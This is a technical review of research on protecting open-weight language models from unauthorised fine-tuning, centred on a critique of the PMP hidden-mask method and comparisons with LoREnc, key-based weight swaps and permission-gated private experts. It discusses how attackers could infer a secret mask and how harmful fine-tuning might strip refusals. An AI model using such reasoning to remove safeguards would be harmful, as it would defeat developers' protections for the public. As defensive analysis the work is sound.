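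The assumption is also hard to reconcile with how PMP chooses its mask. PMP freezes the weights that affected the loss least during the warm-up, and such weights usually have low curvature, although their curvature could change during pre-training. But a random mask freezes many influential weights, so the theory seems to predict that it would hinder fine-tuning more than PMP's mask, when in fact it hindered fine-tuning less.

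### How far the models were trained

The stated pre-training run had 20,000 updates, each on 32 blocks of 256 tokens. This comes to 164 million tokens, or 0.15 tokens per parameter for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 tokens per parameter for their filtered models. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports using 100 tokens per parameter for another method that hides a secret in published weights.

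The learning rate was also low, with a peak of 0.00002. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so under the stated schedule even a weight that always moved in the same direction would travel only about 0.2. A weight that moved up and down at random would end up about 0.002 from its starting point. Models of this kind often start with weights of around 0.02, so many "trained" weights may still have been close to their random starting values. The theory assumes that pre-training had found the best values for these weights, which is very unlikely.

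The base scores are consistent with this. Both models scored close to 50% on SST-2 and QNLI, which each have two about equally common answers, and close to a third on MNLI, which has three answers. On MRPC, about 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered no would get 32%, almost exactly the ordinary model's score. About 69% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so the PMP model could have scored much higher than the ordinary model there by answering "acceptable" more often, without knowing more grammar.

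Wang and colleagues conclude from these scores that PMP preserves the model's abilities, but two models that are both guessing will have similar scores whatever either has learned. Comparing their losses on ordinary text would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The PMP model may have learned less in pre-training, which would make it worse after fine-tuning whether or not the mask was secret.

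Earlier work makes this a real possibility. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that small image networks usually did significantly better when the weights outside a winning ticket were frozen at zero than at their random initial values, except when the ticket was very small. PMP can't use zeros, because they would reveal the mask. The result may not carry over to PMP, though, because Zhou and colleagues chose their masks by the final size of the weights.

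The ordinary GPT-2 is also a weak baseline. After full-parameter fine-tuning it scored 36.4% on matched MNLI, barely better than guessing, compared with 87.5% for RoBERTa. On QQP it scored 56.6%, below the roughly 63% it would get by always answering "not a duplicate". The PMP version did worse still, but since the ordinary model hardly learned these tasks either, the comparison is a poor test of whether the defence prevents learning.

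Wang and colleagues state a single random seed and report no repeated runs. Each model's nine scores come from one pair of pre-trained models, so they are not independent. If the PMP run went badly by chance, all nine scores would be lower. The same pattern in GPT-2 makes chance a less likely explanation, but the smaller difference between random and gradient-based masks could still be noise.

They did not test harmful fine-tuning, although it is one of their reasons for developing PMP. Models at this level could hardly give useful answers to harmful questions anyway. No independent replication or published reply appears to exist as of October 2026.

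### Can the mask stay secret?

Wang and colleagues argue that one or a few measurements of the published model's gradients aren't enough to reliably tell which weights were trained, because the gradients of trained and untrained weights overlap. They assume the person measuring doesn't know what share of the weights was trained or what gradients to expect from each group.

Real attackers would have fewer limits. Anyone with the weights can take as many measurements as they like, and the paper describes the method and gives its default share of 70%. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key.

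The gradient plot also fits poorly with the theory. If pre-training had found the best values for the trained weights, their average gradient would be zero, while the frozen weights could have large average gradients. The plot shows gradients on one held-out input and omits those close to zero for clarity. According to its caption, most of the omitted gradients belong to frozen weights. The theory could still hold, because a weight can have a large gradient on one input and an average gradient of zero. But the pattern suggests that the weights with the least influence in the warm-up still had little influence after pre-training. Because the two groups differ among the omitted gradients, the overlap among the rest is weak evidence that the mask is safe.

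The weights themselves might also reveal the secret subset. Frozen weights keep values from the initial random distribution, while long training changes the distribution of the trained weights. The difference may be faint in these briefly trained models, but a useful model needs far more training, which could make it clearer. The developer must also keep the starting weights secret, because comparing them with the published weights would show which had changed.

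The harm from leaking part of the secret depends on the kind of secret. In El Feghali and colleagues' method, the published model works normally, and a secret key specifies how to swap certain attention heads and neurons between layers. Making these swaps turns the published model into a second model with extra abilities. The swaps affect about 5% of the weights. The developer pre-trains both arrangements together, then teaches the second one the extra abilities. The key for a model with 650 million parameters takes up 12.7 kibibytes.

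El Feghali and colleagues tested the secrecy of their method more directly. A simple detector used the size of the weights to identify the movable ones, with an F1 score of about 54%, where 100% would mean finding all of them with no false alarms. But an attacker also needs to know how to rearrange them. The model had memorised 400 invented biographies in its second arrangement, and it recalled almost none of them even with 90% of the correct swaps. With a PMP mask, an attacker only needs to know which weights the developer trained. A mostly correct guess would let the attacker leave most of the frozen complement unchanged.

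The two methods protect different things. When attackers fine-tuned the published arrangement on half of the biographies, it memorised that half about as fast as an ordinary model but recalled none of the other half. The key therefore protected what the developer had hidden, but it didn't stop others from teaching the model something new. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof, and their largest model has 650 million parameters.

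### Withholding part of the model

A developer can also leave the secret part out of the release. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, remove the strongest few products in the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, four by default. Removing the strongest product of the matrix (2, 1; 1, 2), for example, leaves

```
|  0.5  −0.5 |
| −0.5   0.5 |
```

which turns the input (1, 1) into (0, 0) instead of (3, 3). A large model treated this way is useless on its own. Llama 3's perplexity rose by almost 8,800.

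To restore the model for an authorised task, LoREnc adds the missing products to that task's LoRA adapter. It then removes the four strongest products from the combined adapter and keeps them in secure hardware as a key. The published weights, the rest of the adapter and the key add up to exactly the original model with its adapter.

Ahn and colleagues tried to repair the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 by fine-tuning it without the key. Removing four products per matrix had lowered a score for how well its images matched their prompts from 0.267 to 0.118. One pass over 100,000 training examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Removing 64 products per matrix limited the recovery to 0.187, but made the part of the model they timed on a phone 28% slower for authorised users. They claim that the method resists attacks in practice, but not that it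 is cryptographically secure.

LoREnc's missing part has low rank by design, so a rank-4 adapter on every affected matrix could in principle replace it exactly. Training might not find that adapter, though, and Ahn and colleagues don't say whether their attack trained all the weights or only adapters.

LoREnc leaves the public without a usable model, whereas *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) keeps the public model intact and adds a private part. It uses models that contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and process each token with a few of them. Huang and Singh froze a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, added 32 private experts in two layers and trained these to use software tools. Before the model picks its experts, trusted software checks the user's permission and makes either the public or the private experts in those layers available.

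No private expert ran in any of the 96 test cases that lacked valid permission. On one test of tool use, the model scored 72.0% with the private experts and 50.7% without them. A LoRA adapter with almost the same number of parameters scored 70.7%. On another test, the private experts made almost no difference.

The permission check works only while the developer controls the software, and Huang and Singh assume that users can't change the program or the weights. Anyone who downloaded the private experts could run them without the check. A developer could protect the private experts by keeping them on its own servers and publishing only the public model, but anyone could still fine-tune the public model.

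## How low-rank fine-tuning fares against a hidden subset

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models in two ways, with LoRA and by training every weight. No other published experiment appears to test LoRA on a model with a hidden subset. The table gives the average of the nine published GLUE scores. The paper does not report these averages, so they were calculated for this report.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Full-parameter |
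|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, ordinary | 38.4 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| TinyLlama, PMP | 42.2 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-2, ordinary | 42.1 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-2, PMP | 42.0 | 47.0 | 44.2 |

Hiding the mask with PMP weakened LoRA about as much as it weakened full-parameter training, but did not stop either. PMP lowered all eighteen LoRA scores. On TinyLlama, it lowered LoRA's scores by an average of 7.6 points and those of full-parameter training by 9.1. On GPT-2, the average drops were 6.9 and 7.0 points. LoRA still raised the PMP version of TinyLlama by 16.6 points, 59% of its gain on the ordinary version.

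### How far to trust the averages

On CoLA, MRPC and RTE, even the ordinary TinyLlama hardly did better after fine-tuning than a model that always gives the most common answer. The other six scores are more informative, and on those the two versions started almost level, at 37.4 and 37.0. LoRA gained 74% as much on the PMP version as on the ordinary one, while full-parameter training gained 68% as much. Both methods brought the PMP version to almost the same final score, 59.2 with LoRA and 59.7 with full-parameter training. Full-parameter training lost more to PMP mainly because it had done better on the ordinary model.

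LoRA's lead on GPT-2 comes from a single task, QQP, where full-parameter training of the PMP model reached 38.8% and LoRA reached 71.7%. Without QQP, full-parameter training is ahead by 0.9 points. The GPT-2 scores also look noisy. MNLI has two test sets for the same task, drawn from different kinds of text, and a fine-tuned model usually does about equally well on both. But the PMP model with LoRA scored 32.7% on one and 42.3% on the other.

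PMP lowered scores by fewer points with LoRA than with full-parameter training in nine of the eighteen comparisons and by more in the other nine, so counting tasks doesn't show a clear winner either.

Wang and colleagues do not state the rank, α or learning rate of their LoRA runs, or which matrices had adapters. Lee and colleagues showed that one badly chosen learning rate can easily change the ranking of methods that perform equally well when tuned. If the LoRA runs used a rate chosen for full-parameter training, they were probably undertrained, on both the ordinary and the PMP models. A difference of a point or two between LoRA and full-parameter training therefore can't show which of the two PMP hinders more.

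### How much of a LoRA update lands on the frozen complement

A LoRA correction BA generally changes every entry of the matrix, including the weights that pre-training left frozen. How much of the change lands on them depends on the mask. The rank-1 matrix made from the column (1, 2, 3) and the row (4, 5, 6) is

```
|  4   5   6 |
|  8  10  12 |
| 12  15  18 |
```

The squares of the matrix's entries add up to 1,078. If the frozen complement is the three diagonal entries, their squares add up to 440, or 41% of the total. If it is the top row, the share is 7%. Averaged over every choice of three entries, the share is exactly one third, because three of the nine entries are frozen. The average would be the same for any other 3-by-3 matrix, whatever its rank.

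In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a random 70% mask, the complement has about 5.03 million of the 16.8 million entries. Suppose a rank-16 correction changes a typical entry by 0.001. The squared changes add up to about 16.8, of which about 5.0, or 30%, falls on the complement. A full-parameter update of the same size also puts 30% there. Because the matrix has so many entries, this share barely depends on which random mask is drawn. For a random rank-16 correction, it typically varies by about 0.02 percentage points between masks.

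Low rank thus doesn't protect the complement from change. To leave it unchanged, the 131,072 numbers in A and B would have to satisfy about five million conditions, one for each frozen weight. Some corrections do, such as a rank-16 correction that changes only the trained weights in sixteen rows and leaves the other 4,080 rows as they were. But a user without the mask doesn't know which weights are trained, and nothing in ordinary LoRA training favours such a correction.

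### When the mask follows the gradients

PMP's mask marks the weights with the largest gradients during the warm-up, rather than a random subset. If those weights also have the largest gradients in fine-tuning, the share changes.

In the extreme case where the fine-tuning gradients follow a bell curve and the mask marks exactly the 70% that are largest in magnitude, the smallest 30% hold only about 1.5% of the squared gradient. A first step of plain gradient descent on all the weights would therefore put about 1.5% of its squared size on the complement instead of 30%. The real figure is probably between the two, because pre-training and the new task use different data. Wang and colleagues' plot of gradients after pre-training suggests that it is below 30%, since most of the gradients near zero belong to frozen weights.

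LoRA loses most of this benefit. Its first step multiplies the gradient by AᵀA, which mixes the columns at random, so a weight with a small gradient may still change a lot. At rank 16, if the gradient has no other pattern, the share goes back up to about 29.9%. A pattern common to a whole row survives the mixing, so the share would be lower if PMP had marked some rows almost completely.

However, most people fine-tune with Adam, whose first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. Adam's first full-parameter step therefore also puts about 30% of its squared size on the complement, even if the mask matches the gradients perfectly. The choice of optimiser may matter more here than the choice between LoRA and full-parameter training.

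How much of a LoRA correction falls on unmarked weights also depends on which matrices have adapters. PMP ranks the weights of the whole model together, so the marked share differs between matrices. If a model had two matrices of equal size, with 95% and 45% of their weights marked, the overall share would be 70%, but a correction to the first would put about 5% of its squared size on unmarked weights, and a correction to the second about 55%. Wang and colleagues don't report the share for each matrix or where they put the adapters, so 30% is only a rough estimate for their runs.

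Real updates are also more likely to change some weights than others, which a random mask doesn't reflect. Yu and colleagues compared which weights changed visibly in pairs of full-parameter runs. In one pair, reinforcement learning changed 22% of the model's weights, and these included 68% of the weights changed by distillation. Across four such comparisons, between runs that differed in algorithm, teacher or data, the changed weights overlapped 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as expected by chance.

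In the same distilled model, 37% of the changed weights in a typical matrix were among that matrix's smallest tenth, compared with 12% after supervised training. Part of this comes from rounding, because the 16-bit format can record smaller changes to smaller weights. If long pre-training makes the trained weights grow while the frozen ones keep their small starting values, updates like these would fall on the complement more often than its 30% share suggests. Nobody has measured this in a PMP model.

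### Does a higher learning rate mean a larger disturbance?

In LoRA, the learning rate applies to A and B, not to the weight matrix, and the same rate can produce very different changes in the matrix. LoRA users typically choose a learning rate about ten times higher than for full-parameter training, but this does not necessarily do ten times as much damage.

Suppose the typical entry of A is 1/64 at the start, as is common for a matrix with 4,096 inputs. On the first step, Adam moves each entry of B by about the learning rate η. Each entry of the correction is then α/r times a sum of r such moves, each multiplied by an entry of A. The signs vary, so the sum grows with the square root of r, and the typical change to a weight is

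```
(α/r) × η × √r × (1/64)
```

With α = 32 and r = 16, this is 0.125η. A full-parameter step changes each weight by the full-parameter learning rate, so LoRA at ten times that rate changes a weight by 1.25 times as much. The same calculation gives 5 times as much at rank 1 and 0.31 times as much at rank 256. At the tenfold rate, LoRA's first step can therefore change the weights by a larger or smaller amount than a full-parameter step, depending on the rank.

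Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, show how much LoRA's best learning rate depends on its initialization. They fine-tuned a small Llama model with the usual random A and zero B, and again with B random and A zero. With B random and a constant scale in place of α/r, LoRA's best learning rate was the same as for full-parameter training, and less than a tenth of the best rate for the usual initialization with a scale of 1/r. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also finds that a rate tuned with B random works for full-parameter training of a model's last block.

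Some work supports the opposite idea, that LoRA disturbs a model less. In *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate how the two methods compare under plain gradient descent with the usual initialization and the same learning rate. The squared size of LoRA's change to a weight matrix initially grows r/n times as fast as in full-parameter training, where r is the rank and n is the number of inputs. At rank 16 and n = 4,096, the change itself would be 1/16 as large after the same number of steps.

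Their calculation treats the gradients as random, but in a real run the gradients keep pointing in similar directions. They also regard LoRA's small updates as a handicap and propose making them larger, which users do when they raise α or the learning rate. A user who tunes LoRA well may therefore lose the small updates that would have made it gentler.

The first training step is also a poor guide to later ones. In Thinking Machines' longer runs, B ended with a larger maximum stretch than A, and as B grows, each change to A has more effect on the weights. A survey by He and colleagues reports that LoRA shifted a model's word probabilities less than full-parameter training did during instruction tuning. But this measures behaviour in ordinary models, and a small change in behaviour doesn't imply a small change to the complement.

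The size of an update can easily matter more than where it falls. Yu and colleagues compared distillation with a supervised update about 17 times as large, which would do almost 300 times as much damage if both updates were in equally steep directions. Both runs trained all the weights, so the type of training data can cause large differences even within full-parameter training.

### What the curvature argument predicts for LoRA

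Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is steeper in the complement than in the hidden subset. Suppose the curvature is 20 for each frozen weight and 2 for each trained one, and an unrelated update has a total squared size of 0.01. The trained weights receive 0.007 of that and the frozen ones 0.003. Ignoring the gradient, the loss rises by about

```
½ × (2 × 0.007 + 20 × 0.003)  =  0.037
```

The complement gets 30% of the squared change but causes 81% of the damage. An update of the same size confined to the hidden subset would raise the loss by only 0.01. This calculation doesn't depend on the update's rank, so on average a random LoRA update does as much damage as a random full-parameter one. This is the best argument that PMP should hinder both kinds of fine-tuning equally.

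One can use the same numbers to argue that LoRA should find training easier. Full-parameter training can move along a single frozen weight, where the curvature is 20, so plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate passes 2/20 = 0.1. LoRA with a frozen random A can't change one weight by itself. Each of its possible moves spreads over a whole row, with about 70% of the squared change on trained weights and 30% on frozen ones, so the curvature it meets is close to

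```
0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20  =  7.4
```

in every direction. If A's rows are perpendicular and have length 1, the limit on its learning rate is about 0.27. LoRA avoids the steepest directions because it has too few parameters to single them out. For the same reason it can't find the flattest ones, which an authorised customer uses. Once A is trained as well, LoRA can choose its directions more freely, and the simple average no longer applies.

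Wang and colleagues assume high curvature throughout the complement, which is 30% of the model. Training in only a few directions therefore helps little, because every one of them overlaps the complement. It would help more if only a few directions had high curvature. A random rank-16 adapter captures on average 1/256 of the squared length of any particular direction in the matrix, so one high-curvature direction among millions would barely affect it.

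Training doesn't choose directions at random, and a useful direction may be much less steep than average. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) tested how much LoRA's directions matter in an ordinary model. In one experiment, the frozen output directions shared only a quarter of their squared length with those that unrestricted LoRA had learned. Training with them still recovered 91% of the accuracy gap between a poor choice of frozen directions and unrestricted LoRA on a science-question test, and 87% on a formatting task. LoRA can therefore miss much of the best set of directions and still learn well. Whether this holds for a PMP model depends on whether its useful directions are also its steep ones, which the GLUE scores don't measure.

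All eighteen scores fell, so LoRA didn't escape the effect of PMP by using fewer directions. Its usual learning rates and dense updates didn't make it fail completely either. The data don't show whether PMP affected LoRA slightly less than full fine-tuning or just as much, nor do they show whether curvature played any role.

### Training weights that pre-training left out

An older experiment gives a reason to doubt that training the complement causes the damage. To reduce the compute needed for pre-training, Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPDF*, held a random 50% or 75% of the weights in most of a model's matrices at zero throughout pre-training. They then released those weights and trained all the model's weights during fine-tuning. In PMP's terms, all of this fine-tuning was done without respecting the mask.

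Fine-tuning all the weights worked better than leaving the untrained ones at zero. One test compared a small GPT-2 model that had 75% of its weights left out of pre-training with a model that trained all its weights from the start. On WebNLG, a test of turning data into text, the small GPT-2 model scored 1.48 BLEU points lower when fine-tuning kept the left-out weights at zero, and 0.78 points lower when fine-tuning trained every weight.

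A 1.3-billion-parameter model, close in size to TinyLlama, did even better. Leaving out half its weights during pre-training lowered its scores by only 0.1 to 0.6 BLEU points on three such tests. It struggled more with summarising, where perplexity rose from 8.28 to 9.21. In some matrices, fine-tuning also moved the weights further from their starting point than it did in an ordinary model, so the untrained weights made some difference to fine-tuning.

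This is only indirect evidence about PMP. Thangarasa and colleagues set the untrained weights to zero instead of random values, used a mask that did not follow gradients, and did not try LoRA. Their scores for generated text also aren't comparable with accuracy on GLUE. But they pre-trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, more than a hundred times the number in the PMP experiments, and their results make it unlikely that fine-tuning always goes badly when it changes weights that pre-training never touched. If PMP does hinder fine-tuning, the cause may be the random values in the complement, the choice of mask or the short pre-training.

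### Methods that leave the stored weights unchanged

Wang and colleagues' argument holds only if fine-tuning changes the frozen weights. It still applies to a LoRA adapter kept in a separate file, because the model computes with W + BA, exactly as if those weights had changed. Bottleneck adapters and prefixes are different because they add computation that generally doesn't correspond to any change in the existing weights. The table extends the argument to the main PEFT methods. Its predictions are untested inferences except where the last column gives a result.

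| What the user trains | Effect on the frozen complement | Prediction | Result with PMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | changes it | hindered | all 18 scores lower |
| LoRA | changes it | hindered | all 18 scores lower |
| LoRA with the secret mask applied | none | not hindered | untested |
| Sparse update with an unrelated mask | about 30% of the changed weights lie in it | hindered | untested |
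| (IA)³ | rescales it along with the trained weights | hindered, perhaps less | untested |
| Biases only | changes only biases outside the mask | little hindrance | untested |
| Bottleneck adapter | none | argument doesn't apply | untested |
| Prefix or prompt | none | argument doesn't apply | untested |
| LoReFT | none | argument doesn't apply | untested |

An authorised LoRA user would train the masked correction M⊙(BA), which takes more computation than ordinary LoRA. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) uses this formula to restrict LoRA to selected neurons in an ordinary model. Wang and colleagues' authorised runs trained the marked weights directly, so it is unknown whether a customer using LoRA could also benefit from having the mask.

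(IA)³ multiplies whole rows by trained factors, so large weights change more than small ones. If the trained weights had grown to a typical size of 0.04 while the frozen ones stayed at 0.02, the frozen complement would get about 10% of the squared change instead of 30%. In a briefly trained model, where trained and frozen weights are still about the same size, its share would be close to 30%.

Bottleneck adapters and prefixes may not work well, even though the argument doesn't cover them. Suppose a frozen weight multiplies an input of 2. Raising the weight by 0.1 raises the layer's output by 0.2, and an adapter after the layer can add the same 0.2 without changing the weight. Later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so if the loss is steep because those layers are sensitive to such changes, it will be just as steep for the adapter.

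These methods also depend on what the base model already computes. *AdapterTune* (2026) compares training small adapters inside frozen image models with training only a new output layer and with training the whole model. The same comparison would be informative for PMP, but Wang and colleagues don't report a run that trains only a new output layer. Such a run leaves the base weights unchanged, so if the PMP model still did worse than the ordinary one, its pre-training must have produced less useful features. If it did equally well, and fell behind only when training changed the base weights, the case for an obstacle specific to fine-tuning would be much stronger.

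### Weaker adaptation and protected safeguards

GLUE tests whether a model can learn to classify sentences. PMP made the models worse at this after fine-tuning, but none of them had a safeguard that fine-tuning could remove.

Making a model generally harder to fine-tune is not enough to protect a safeguard, because an attacker may need only a small change. For example, fine-tuning might raise the share of harmful requests that an ordinary model answers from 5% to 90%. If a defence removed 41% of that gain, the same proportion that PMP removed from LoRA's gain on TinyLlama across all nine scores, the model would still answer 55%. There is no reason to expect the same proportion for refusals, but the example shows that a defence can clearly lower the average score and still leave a model answering many harmful requests.

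PMP might even make refusals more fragile. According to its designers, fine-tuning without the mask damages what the model learned before. That damage could extend to refusals, even if the developer trained them into the hidden subset, leaving a model that is less capable and also refuses less. A test would have to measure refusals, the quality of harmful answers and general ability together, after both LoRA and full-parameter training.

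Deng and colleagues set a clearer standard by comparing SOPHON's protected models with models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues could make the same comparison without naming a forbidden task. Without that comparison, we don't know whether 58.8% after LoRA means that PMP removed most of the benefit of pre-training or only a little.
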